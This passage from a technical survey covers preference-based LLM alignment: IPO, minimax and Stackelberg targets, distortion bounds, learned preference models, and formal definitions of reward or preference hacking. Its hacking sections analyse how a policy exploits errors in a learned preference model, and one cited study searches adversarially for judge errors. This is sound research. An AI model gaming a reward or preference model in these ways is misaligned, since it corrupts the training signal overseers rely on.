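Each labelled pair, with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, enters once in each order, with results 1 and 0. Averaging the two squared errors and dropping constants gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The loss has a single minimum only if $\mu$ covers the same responses as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If a response never appears in the data, the loss does not determine its probability.

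If all pairs are equally common, the loss leaves the cycle of A, B and C in its reference proportions. With $\tau=0.1$, the target for each comparison is a lead of 5 for the winner. A beats B 70% of the time, so the target for $g(A)-g(B)$ is $+5$ in 70% of cases and $-5$ in the rest, which averages 2. The averages for $g(B)-g(C)$ and $g(C)-g(A)$ are also 2. But these three differences always add up to zero, so the best fit sets each of them to zero. Using a fixed opponent reduces the preference relation to a score, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly writes IPO as ordinary RLHF, with the average win rate against the reference policy as the reward.

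IPO therefore depends on the mix of candidates, as the Bradley-Terry reward does. If A makes up half of the opponent's answers and B and C a quarter each, then with $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy IPO gives C about 51%, A 31% and B 19%. The odds of C over B rise by a factor of 2.7, compared with 56 for the Bradley-Terry reward, mostly because the two scores are on different scales. Near even odds, a difference in fitted reward is about four times the difference in Borda score, so IPO with $\tau=0.025$ would shift the odds about as much as the Bradley-Terry reward does.

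Without the KL penalty, the best reply to "always A" is "always C", which loses to "always B" seven times in ten. Using the minimax winner as the opponent does not help. A, B and C each win half their comparisons against it, so every mixture of the three scores the same. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that IPO does not guarantee robustness against stronger opponents.

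It can also miss a Condorcet winner. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed $\mu$ there are preferences under which IPO, with a uniform reference policy, does not give the Condorcet winner the highest probability. In the earlier example with five annotators, IPO ranks the Condorcet winner $y_3$ above $y_1$ only if $y_2$ makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. Chen and colleagues also show that a suitable $\mu$ always exists, but finding it requires some knowledge of the preferences.

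The names of these methods are easy to confuse. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call their objective ΨPO. *Generalized* preference optimization is a family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that apply different convex functions to $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$. *General* preference optimization trains a policy on the scores of a preference model that can represent cycles. Both are abbreviated GPO, and Cai and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a game between an attacker who writes prompts and a defender who answers them.

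### Opponents that adapt

The minimax winner's guarantee covers every opponent, but only while the opponent cannot see the sampled answer.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, drop that condition. They take their name from Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower reads the answer before giving its own. Without KL penalties, the leader's problem is

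$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{y'} P(y\succ y')\Big].$$

The leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees the actual response before replying. A single response is therefore always optimal, the one with the highest worst-case win rate. In the running example, this rate is 0.3 for A, B and C and 0.2 for D, so A, B, C and any mixture of them are optimal. The follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B, and wins 70% of the time.

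KL penalties on both players make the solution unique. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, who use such a game to search for a judge's errors, derive a closed form for any payoff. With preferences as the payoff it reads

$$\omega(y'\mid y) = \frac{\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid y)\,e^{P(y'\succ y)/\tau_F}}{Z(y)}, \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, Z(y)^{-\tau_F/\tau_L}.$$

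Here $\omega$ is the follower's policy, $\tau_F$ and $\tau_L$ are the penalty weights for follower and leader, and $Z(y)$ makes the follower's probabilities sum to 1. $Z(y)$ is large when the follower has good replies to $y$, so the leader avoids such answers. With both weights at 0.1 and uniform reference policies, the follower replies to A with C 86% of the time, and the leader chooses A, B and C about 32% of the time each and D about 4% of the time.

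Because the running example is symmetric, it hides some of the differences between the targets. The uneven cycle from earlier, where A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.6, brings them out:

| Target, without KL penalties | Running example | Uneven cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Best against an even mixture of A, B and C | Any mixture of A, B and C | Always A |
| Minimax winner | One third each | A and B one sixth each, C two thirds |
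| Stackelberg leader | Any mixture of A, B and C | Any mixture of A and C |

The leader's rule depends only on each response's worst comparison, so it can favour a response that loses to all the others. Suppose D had a win rate of 0.45 against each of A, B and C. The leader would choose D, because 0.45 is better than 0.3, but the minimax winner would still give D no probability.

The follower is useful when users can ask for another answer. Suppose a user's favourite is A. Two independent draws from the minimax winner include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the leader instead picks evenly among A, B and C and the follower then replies to each previous answer in turn, the chance of seeing A is 67% within two answers and 100% within three.

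Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Their leader tied with a policy trained toward the minimax winner, and the follower's revisions beat the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. The same preference model supplied the training signal and scored these comparisons, so they are better evidence that the optimization worked than that the answers improved. In a model with 8 billion parameters, revision raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 35% to 45%, but accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 72% to 62%.

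### The case for the minimax winner

When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax winner always gives that response. The Stackelberg leader does too, since only a Condorcet winner wins at least half the time against every other response. When there is no Condorcet winner, Liu and colleagues prove that the minimax winner must mix responses, and that without ties it mixes at least three. If it mixed only two, one would beat the other, and always giving the better one would win more than half the time against the mixture. No policy can do that against a minimax winner.

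Adding a poor response can change a reward-trained policy, but a Condorcet winner remains the winner as long as it also beats the new response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with rankings that match the five-annotator example. A reward fitted on $y_1$ and $y_3$ alone ranks the majority's choice, $y_3$, first. Adding $y_2$, which every annotator ranks below $y_1$, makes the reward rank $y_1$ first, although no annotator's preference between $y_1$ and $y_3$ has changed. The minimax winner is still $y_3$, because $y_3$ also beats $y_2$.

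Adding an exact copy to the pool has no effect either. If A appears twice, the minimax winner splits A's third between the copies and leaves B and C at one third each, whereas a fitted reward would shift in favour of C.

The minimax winner gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. In the running example, this set is A, B and C. Some members of the set may still get no probability. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games whose payoff is some other function of the preference probabilities. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for keeping the Condorcet and Smith properties. A broad class of payoffs meets these conditions, so the properties do not depend on exact preference values.

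The Smith guarantee requires the judge to satisfy certain antisymmetry conditions, which several preference models in use do not guarantee. For example, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first may give probabilities for $y$ over $y'$ and for $y'$ over $y$ that do not sum to 1. Averaging its estimate for $y$ over $y'$ with 1 minus its estimate for $y'$ over $y$ restores antisymmetry, but does not ensure that the result is accurate.

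### How often against how much

A win rate measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.2 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 40% get 1 from Y and 0 from X. Average utility is 0.12 for X and 0.40 for Y. If people reliably choose the response that gives them more utility, X wins most comparisons, so the minimax winner always gives X. A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty also always gives X, because with only two responses, the one that wins most comparisons gets the higher reward.

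More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities. For instance, a preference probability of one half may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps disagree strongly. They also review results showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of types in the population.

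In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a method can lose. In their model, each person has utilities $u(y)$ between 0 and 1, comparable across people, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The parameter $\eta$, in the notation of Halpern and colleagues, measures how reliably choices follow utility. When two responses differ in utility by 0.2, a person picks the better one with probability 0.55 if $\eta=1$ and 0.88 if $\eta=10$. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method selects, so the best possible distortion is 1. In the example with X and Y, if $\eta=10$, X wins 53% of comparisons and the ratio is 3.3.

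With unlimited comparisons, the minimax winner has a distortion of

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1},$$

which is 1.08 for $\eta=1$, 2.5 for $\eta=5$ and 5.0 for $\eta=10$. For large $\eta$ it is about $\eta/2$. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less when each person contributes one comparison. Reward learning without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and the known upper bound grows like $\eta^2$.

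Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy widens the gap between the minimax winner and reward learning. The minimax winner keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same limit, while the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially in $\eta$.

The upper bound for the minimax winner has a short proof, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out. Let $c=\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12$. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

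$$\sigma(\eta(u-v))-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u - c\,v.$$

The inequality holds because the curve $\sigma(\eta d)-\tfrac12$ is concave for $d$ between 0 and 1. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\eta/4$, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope $c$. The tangent bound proves the inequality when $u\ge v$. When $u<v$, the straight-line bound proves it after a change of sign.

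Now let $y$ come from a policy $\pi$ and $y'$ from the policy $q$ with the highest average utility, and average over people. Writing $W$ for average utility,

$$-\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) \;\le\; P(\pi\succ q)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}W(\pi) - c\,W(q),$$

and hence

$$W(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{4}{\eta}\big(c\,W(q)-\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)\big).$$

Setting the exploitability to zero gives the distortion formula. For a policy that is only close to a minimax winner, the bound weakens in proportion to the exploitability. With $\eta=5$, an exploitability of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed average utility by 0.04. The bound uses exploitability under the true preferences, so a small value under a learned model $\hat P$ does not give this bound.

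The distortion formula grows with $\eta$ because more reliable choices carry less information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Someone who is nearly certain to pick the better response will do so whether it is slightly or much better.

Brodkey and colleagues reduce the loss by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Their method learns a single policy that meets the distortion bound in every group, even when groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite, if the KL limit lets the policy always give it. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the minimax winner of the whole population.

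### Random answers, near-copies and shares

A policy that mixes responses can give contradictory answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency matters, and propose a single leader response instead. Liu and colleagues favor mixing because a policy that always gives one response can suppress minority views, especially on matters of opinion.

Both points have limits. The mixture picks a response at random without regard to the user, so someone who wants A may well get B. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user, each of which gets utility 1 from its own favourite response and 0 from the other's. Every fixed mixture achieves an average utility of one half, while a policy with access to the user's type can achieve 1. Minorities also lose their protection when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two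 responses, the minimax winner gives that response every time.

Some researchers want the policy to match people's preferences, so that a response that 51% of people prefer appears 51% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no game whose payoff is a smooth function of the preference probabilities achieves this exactly. The result covers games without a KL penalty, and it is not known whether another form of regularization could achieve matching. Researchers who want matching therefore need a target other than the minimax winner.

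Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can change the minimax winner, however close the copy is. Suppose A′ does exactly as well as A against B and C but beats A itself with probability 0.51. The minimax winner then gives A′ the full third of the probability that A had, and A gets nothing. If 0.51 became 0.49, A would get it back. Users would hardly notice, because the two versions together keep one third. But the probability of an individual response can depend on differences far too small for any judge to measure reliably, so it is safer to compare minimax policies by their total probability on groups of similar answers.

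## Defining hacking when there is no true reward

Most definitions of reward hacking compare a true reward with a proxy for it. Cyclic preferences have no true reward, so a definition has to compare the true preferences $P$ with the learned model $\hat P$ directly. There are at least three ways to do this, and they give different results in some simple cases.

### The definition for rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if the permitted policies include a pair $\pi, \pi'$ with

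$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The definition covers every pair of policies, not only the best policy for the proxy, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum and its path is hard to predict.

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms has both a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another set. But this pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always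 cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same average, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically. With a single prompt, this is because average reward is linear in the response probabilities, so a small change in those probabilities raises or lowers it depending on the direction of the change. Unless the two rewards agree up to an added constant and a positive factor, or one is constant, some direction raises one average and lowers the other.

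The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small region where the probabilities can vary freely, so considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not avoid the result. Finite sets of policies do allow unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. For a single prompt, the condition is that the policies' response probabilities must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and the only non-trivial alternative to their true order is the opposite order, which is hackable.

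### Three versions for preferences

The most direct translation is a reversal, a pair of policies that the true preferences and the learned model rank in opposite ways:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') < \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat P(\pi \succ \pi') > \tfrac12.$$

In the running example, the comparison between "always D" and "always A" is a reversal, because D beats A with probability 0.2 under $P$ but 0.6 under $\hat P$.

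If every margin were a difference of rewards, $m(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$, one policy's margin over another would be the difference in their average rewards, and a reversal would exactly fit Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the margin of $y$ over $y''$ would then have to equal the margin of $y$ over $y'$ plus that of $y'$ over $y''$. Cyclic preferences and Bradley-Terry preferences both violate this. Under Bradley-Terry, if each of two steps raises the reward by 1, each has a margin of 0.23, but the margin across both is 0.38 instead of 0.46.

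A second version compares the result of training with its starting point. It follows Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, who find the definition of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive to be useful in practice. Under their definition, hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy, provided that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Without that condition, optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward would count as hacking, although nobody would have thought it a reasonable proxy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, which correlates with short journeys under normal driving. The optimized policy blocks the on-ramps so that the motorway stays clear. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward, and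 the score it gave fell from 16.4 to 9.2 after optimization without regularization.

For preferences, let $\hat\pi^\star$ be the minimax winner under $\hat P$. The second definition says that hacking occurs when this policy truly loses to the reference policy:

$$P(\hat\pi^\star \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \tfrac12.$$

In the running example, $\hat\pi^\star$ always gives D. If the reference policy is an even mixture of the four responses, $\hat\pi^\star$ wins only 27.5% of comparisons with it, so this is hacking. The correlation requirement also carries over to preferences. For pairs drawn from this reference policy, the true and learned margins have a correlation of 0.12, so $\hat P$ is barely a reasonable proxy. If the reference policy instead gives D only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the correlation rises to 0.94, but the learned minimax winner is still D and wins only about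 20% of comparisons with the reference policy. A learned preference model can therefore correlate strongly with the true preferences on the reference policy's responses and still have a minimax winner that loses most comparisons with that policy.

The third version follows the course of training. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same condition from one training step to the next. Exploitability can take the place of reward, with the direction reversed because lower is better:

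$$\mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P}(\pi_{t+1}) < \mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P}(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Expl}_{P}(\pi_{t+1}) > \mathrm{Expl}_{P}(\pi_t).$$

In the running example, the drift from the even mixture to "always D" meets this condition at every step.

Hacking can usually be identified earlier with the third version, which is stepwise, than with the second, which compares the policy with its starting point. On the best-of-$n$ curve of Gao and colleagues, hacking would begin at the peak under the third version, but only at twice the peak's distance from the starting policy under the second, after all the gains are gone.

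### When reversals are unavoidable

The analogue of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for reversals is derived here and is not a published result. Take one prompt with $n$ responses. Let $M$ be the matrix of true margins, with entries $M_{ij} = P(y_i \succ y_j) - \tfrac12$, and let $\hat M$ be the matrix of learned margins. Both are antisymmetric, so $M^\top = -M$ and $\hat M^\top = -\hat M$. If $p$ and $q$ are the vectors of response probabilities of two policies, the true margin of $p$ over $q$ is $p^\top M q$, which is zero when $p = q$.

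**Theorem.** Suppose that the learned margins are not all zero. If no two policies form a reversal, then $M = c\hat M$ for some constant $c \ge 0$.

1. Let $q$ be an interior policy, one that gives every response a positive probability, and let $w$ be any vector. Subtract the multiple of $q$ that makes the entries of $w$ sum to zero, and call the result $v$. Both $q^\top M q$ and $q^\top \hat M q$ are zero, so $v^\top M q = w^\top M q$ and $v^\top \hat M q = w^\top \hat M q$. For a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, $p = q + \varepsilon v$ is also a policy, and its margins over $q$ are $\varepsilon\, w^\top M q$ and $\varepsilon\, w^\top \hat M q$. Without reversals, these two numbers never have opposite signs.

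2. This holds for every $w$. If $Mq$ and $\hat M q$ were not parallel, or pointed in opposite directions, some $w$ would have a positive product with one and a negative product with the other. So whenever $\hat M q \ne 0$, we have $Mq = c(q)\,\hat M q$ with $c(q) \ge 0$.

3. The factor $c(q)$ is the same for all these policies. Take two of them, $q$ and $q'$, for which $\hat M q$ and $\hat M q'$ are not parallel. Their average $\bar q$ is another interior policy, and step 2 gives
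$$c(\bar q)\,(\hat M q + \hat M q') = c(q)\,\hat M q + c(q')\,\hat M q'.$$
Because the two vectors are independent, $c(q) = c(\bar q) = c(q')$. If $\hat M q$ and $\hat M q'$ are parallel, compare each policy with a third whose vector points in another direction. Such a policy exists because a non-zero antisymmetric matrix has rank at least 2. If $\hat M_{ij} \ne 0$, for example, column $i$ has a zero in row $i$ where column $j$ does not, and the opposite holds in row $j$.

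4. Hence $(M - c\hat M)q = 0$ for every interior $q$ with $\hat M q \ne 0$. These policies span the whole space, so $M = c\hat M$.

A reversal is impossible if and only if one of the two relations is indifferent between all responses, or one relation's margins are a positive multiple of the other's.

Two special cases agree with this. With only two responses there is one margin, so any model that picks the right winner has a margin proportional to the true one. No reversals occur, because whichever policy gives the better response more often is preferred under both relations. If all margins are differences of rewards, proportional margins mean proportional reward differences, which is the earlier theorem for a single prompt.

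With several prompts, the same argument shows that the same constant must apply to every prompt. A model that is exactly right on one prompt but halves the margins on another therefore has reversals. Because the proof compares only policies that are close together, the theorem also holds inside any KL limit around a reference policy that gives every response some probability.

A model can have reversals even if it picks the right winner for every pair of responses. Suppose the true preference $P$ is the even cycle of A, B and C from the running example, but the learned model $\hat P$ is the uneven cycle from earlier, where A beats B with probability 0.9, and B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. The policy "always A" then wins 0.43 of comparisons under $P$ and 0.57 under $\hat P$ against a policy that answers B a third of the time and C otherwise.

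Economists have studied such margins since Fishburn introduced them in 1982 as a form of utility that does not require transitive preferences. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains that they reduce to ordinary expected utility when every margin is a difference of two utilities. The closest published result to the theorem is in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), which states that two margin functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries differ only by a scale factor. The theorem above assumes less, because one relation may have a tie where the other has a winner, as long as the two never contradict each other.

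### What a reversal does not tell us

The harm that reversals can do depends on how large the model's errors are, which the theorem does not take into account. If no learned probability is off by more than 0.001, the true and learned margins between any two policies also differ by at most 0.001, so in every reversal both margins are within 0.001 of a tie.

Several authors therefore set a minimum difference $\varepsilon$. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a pair of policies only if their true rewards differ by more than $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies learned models of an environment, requires the two models to rank the policies in opposite orders, each by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper uses "exploitable" to mean such a reversal, not exploitability in a game. In the running example, "always D" truly loses to "always A" by 0.3 but wins under $\hat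 P$ by only 0.1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the pair counts under the first rule but not the second.

The theorem also does not establish whether training will reach the policies concerned. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability far from guarantees hacking. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find these policies if they require complex behaviour; for example, a robot trained to wash dishes will not learn to solve climate change.

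Substantial reversals occur in practice, at least between individual responses. Formenti and colleagues call a prompt and two responses $\varepsilon$-adversarial if the average of several preference models reverses the true preference and the true margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. They trained two policies to produce pairs on which five preference models disagreed, and used a separate language model to supply the "true" preferences. On new prompts, 9.6% of the trained policies' pairs were reversals with high disagreement, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies. Most of the trained policies' reversals had a large true margin, since 7.0% of their pairs still counted at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where the true probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. But this test covers only single pairs of responses, and it would not flag the model above that picks every winner correctly.

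Munos and colleagues mention that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. The theorem gives a reason for caution. A reward for 100 responses has 99 independent differences, whereas a preference relation has 4,950 margins, all of which must be in proportion to rule out reversals. Formenti and colleagues also argue, heuristically, that preference models are easier to hack than reward models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers a little experimental support. In a preliminary test, a judge chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one at a time, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would make it harder to fool. The pairwise judge was hacked faster than the baseline during training, because its choices depended on things other than correctness. The test used a language model as the judge and didn't search for a minimax winner,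 so it doesn't settle whether optimizing preferences directly helps avoid reward hacking.

### Winning every step without improving

With a reward, a policy that improves at every step must end better than it started. If preferences are cyclic, a policy can be preferred to its predecessor at every step and still not be preferred to the initial policy, even when the learned preference model is perfect.

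Suppose that $\hat P = P$ and that each training step replaces the policy with the best reply to it. Training that starts at "always C" moves to "always B", then to "always A", and then back to "always C". Each new policy beats its predecessor 70% of the time under $P$, but exploitability stays at 0.2, so beating the last checkpoint is not evidence of progress.

Losing a comparison does not prove hacking either. After two steps the policy always answers A and loses to the starting policy in 70% of comparisons, although the learned model has no errors to exploit. A policy can also lose to its predecessor while improving. For example, switching from "always C" to a policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each lowers exploitability from 0.2 to 0.05, but the new policy wins only 45% of comparisons with the old one.

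This cycling does not count as hacking under any of the three definitions. When $\hat P = P$, there are no reversals, the learned minimax winner is a true minimax winner and so cannot lose to the reference policy, and the two exploitabilities always rise and fall together.

Comparing every checkpoint with the same opponent also avoids cycles. As with IPO, a fixed opponent reduces the preferences to a score, so the definition of Skalse and colleagues applies directly. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) track training this way in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, using a separate language model to estimate the win rate over the reference policy. But the score depends on the opponent. For instance, "always A" and the minimax winner score the same against an even mixture of A, B and C.

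### Where the definitions disagree

A reversal is the weakest of the three conditions, since hacking in the second or third sense requires a reversal, but a reversal need not lead to either. If there are no reversals and $\hat P$ is not indifferent between all responses, then by the theorem the true margins are a non-negative multiple of the learned ones. The learned minimax winner therefore cannot truly lose to the reference policy, and true exploitability cannot rise while learned exploitability falls.

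| Situation | Is there a reversal? | Does the learned winner truly lose to the reference? | Does true exploitability rise as learned exploitability falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D overrated, reference an even mixture of A, B, C and D | Yes | Yes, it wins 0.275 | Yes, from 0.075 to 0.3 |
| D overrated, reference "always D" | Yes | No, they tie | No, both stay the same |
| Right winners but wrong margins, reference an even mixture of A, B and C | Yes | No, they tie | Yes, from 0 to 0.1 |
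| Perfect model, policy cycling through C, B and A | No | No | No |

In the second row, the starting policy, "always D", already exploits the error. It is the minimax winner under $\hat P$, so training doesn't change it, and its true exploitability remains 0.3. Wahi warns that a stepwise signal can miss an exploit present from the start. The reference policy is an equally poor baseline here because it has the same fault.

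In the third row, the learned model is the uneven cycle, whose minimax winner favours C. Training starts from the even mixture, which is the true minimax winner. It lowers the learned exploitability from 0.1 to 0 but raises the true exploitability from 0 to 0.1. The second definition does not count this as hacking, because every mixture of A, B and C ties with the even one under the true preference.

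If the target is the minimax winner, true exploitability is the most relevant quantity, and its level matters as well as whether it rises or falls. Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy shows only whether training did more harm than good, but it requires just one opponent instead of a search for the strongest.

Other accounts of hacking describe its causes or symptoms. Gupta and colleagues use "preference hacking" informally for a policy that exploits a preference model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. *Sail into the Headwind* distinguishes hacking in which chance variation in the data makes poor responses look too good from hacking in which it makes decent responses look too bad. In a preference relation, a single error has both effects, because overrating D against A by 0.4 also underrates A against D by 0.4.

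In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) look for hacking inside the learned model, which represents quality along several dimensions. They treat it as a sign of hacking when the differences between a policy's responses become concentrated in one dimension. This signal is easy to monitor because it needs no outside evaluation, but by itself it is not enough to distinguish an exploited error from a real improvement in one respect.

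The same limit applies to exploitability under $\hat P$. Cai and colleagues describe a small duality gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment in the game that the preferences define. In the game defined by $\hat P$, "always D" has a gap of zero, which is the best possible certificate. Its gap under $P$ is 0.6, but measuring that requires comparisons from the people whose preferences count.

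## Learning the preference model and bounding the damage from its errors

Any method that trains a policy against a learned preference model $\hat P$ can inherit the model's errors. The harm from an error depends on its size and on which pairs of responses it affects. A small average error on $\hat P$'s training data does not guarantee that the harm will be small, because training may move the policy toward responses that are rare in that data.

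### Training a pairwise model

Fitting a pairwise preference model means minimizing the cross-entropy

$$L(\hat P) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[I \log \hat P(y\succ y'\mid x) + (1-I)\log\big(1-\hat P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $I$ is 1 if the annotator chose $y$ and 0 otherwise. A Bradley-Terry reward model minimizes the same loss, but its $\hat P$ can depend only on the difference between two rewards.

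In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an ordinary language model to compare pairs of responses. They put the prompt and the two responses, labelled A and B, into a single text and trained the model to continue it with the letter of the better response. They used the probability of the letter A as $\hat P$. To reduce position bias, they randomly swapped the two responses during training. Swapping does not guarantee antisymmetry, so averaging over both orders still makes sense.

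Trained from the same base model on the same comparisons, this model did at least as well as a Bradley-Terry reward model on most of RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 74.2% to 80.7% with Gemma-2B and from 87.8% to 94.8% with Llama-3-8B. In the other three categories, the two models were within two percentage points of each other. The ability to represent cyclic preferences cannot explain the gain, because each test item is a single pair with a known better answer. A mistake in a solution may be easier to spot when there is another solution to compare it with.

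The drawback is that a preference model needs more computation than a reward model. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 passes through the preference model, whereas a reward model needs eight passes to score them all.

### Embeddings and the split into two parts

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the cost by computing a vector for each response separately, which it calls a preference embedding. In the smallest version each response has two coordinates, $(a,b)$, and the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are

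$$s(y,y') = a\,b' - b\,a'.$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. If $b=1$ for every response, then $s=a-a'$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the reward. If the vectors can point in any direction, the model can also represent cyclic preferences. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, give a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.70, almost exactly as A, B and C do in the running example. Larger versions use $2k$ coordinates and sum $k$ terms of this form.

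Two coordinates cannot represent the whole running example, because D loses to A, B and C. That would require the vectors of A, B and C to lie in one half of the plane, and the vectors of a three-way cycle never do. Four coordinates are enough here. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of coordinates there is some cycle that the model cannot combine with a response that beats every member of it. Their hybrid model therefore adds an explicit reward:

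$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^\top W\, v(y'), \qquad W^\top = -W.$$

In the running example, a reward for D that is $\ln 4$ below the others accounts for all of D's losses, so the vectors only have to represent the cycle. The model computes both the reward and the vector in a single pass per response.

This model's split into a reward and a cyclic part is unique only after someone chooses a distribution of responses against which the cyclic part must average to zero. The reward depends on that choice, so it is not simply the part of quality on which everyone agrees. As with the Bradley-Terry fit, if A is more common than B and C, then C gets a higher reward than A, and B gets a lower one. Unlike in that fit, the cyclic part changes to compensate, so the predicted preferences stay the same.

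### When every error is small

Suppose that every learned probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A win rate is an average of such probabilities, so it is also within $\varepsilon$. If $\pi'$ is the strongest true competitor of $\pi$, then

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') \;\ge\; \hat P(\pi\succ\pi') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P}(\pi) - \varepsilon,$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{Expl}_P(\pi) \le \mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P}(\pi) + \varepsilon.$$

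Exploitability grows by at most $\varepsilon$, so the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, grows by at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound for rewards that corresponds to the exploitability bound has $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, because the learned reward can be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. The preference game's value is one half under every relation, so only the chosen policy's comparisons can introduce an error.

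The Bradley-Terry fit to the running example shows that the bound can be tight. When all four responses are equally common, the fit's largest error is 0.2, on the pairs in the cycle. The policy "always A" has an exploitability of 0 under this fit and 0.2 under the true preferences.

The model that overrates D has a larger error, 0.4. The true exploitability of "always D" is 0.3, within the bound of 0.4. The difference of 0.1 is D's learned margin over its competitors, since the error does no harm until it exceeds that margin. The duality gap grows from 0 to 0.6, within its bound of 0.8.

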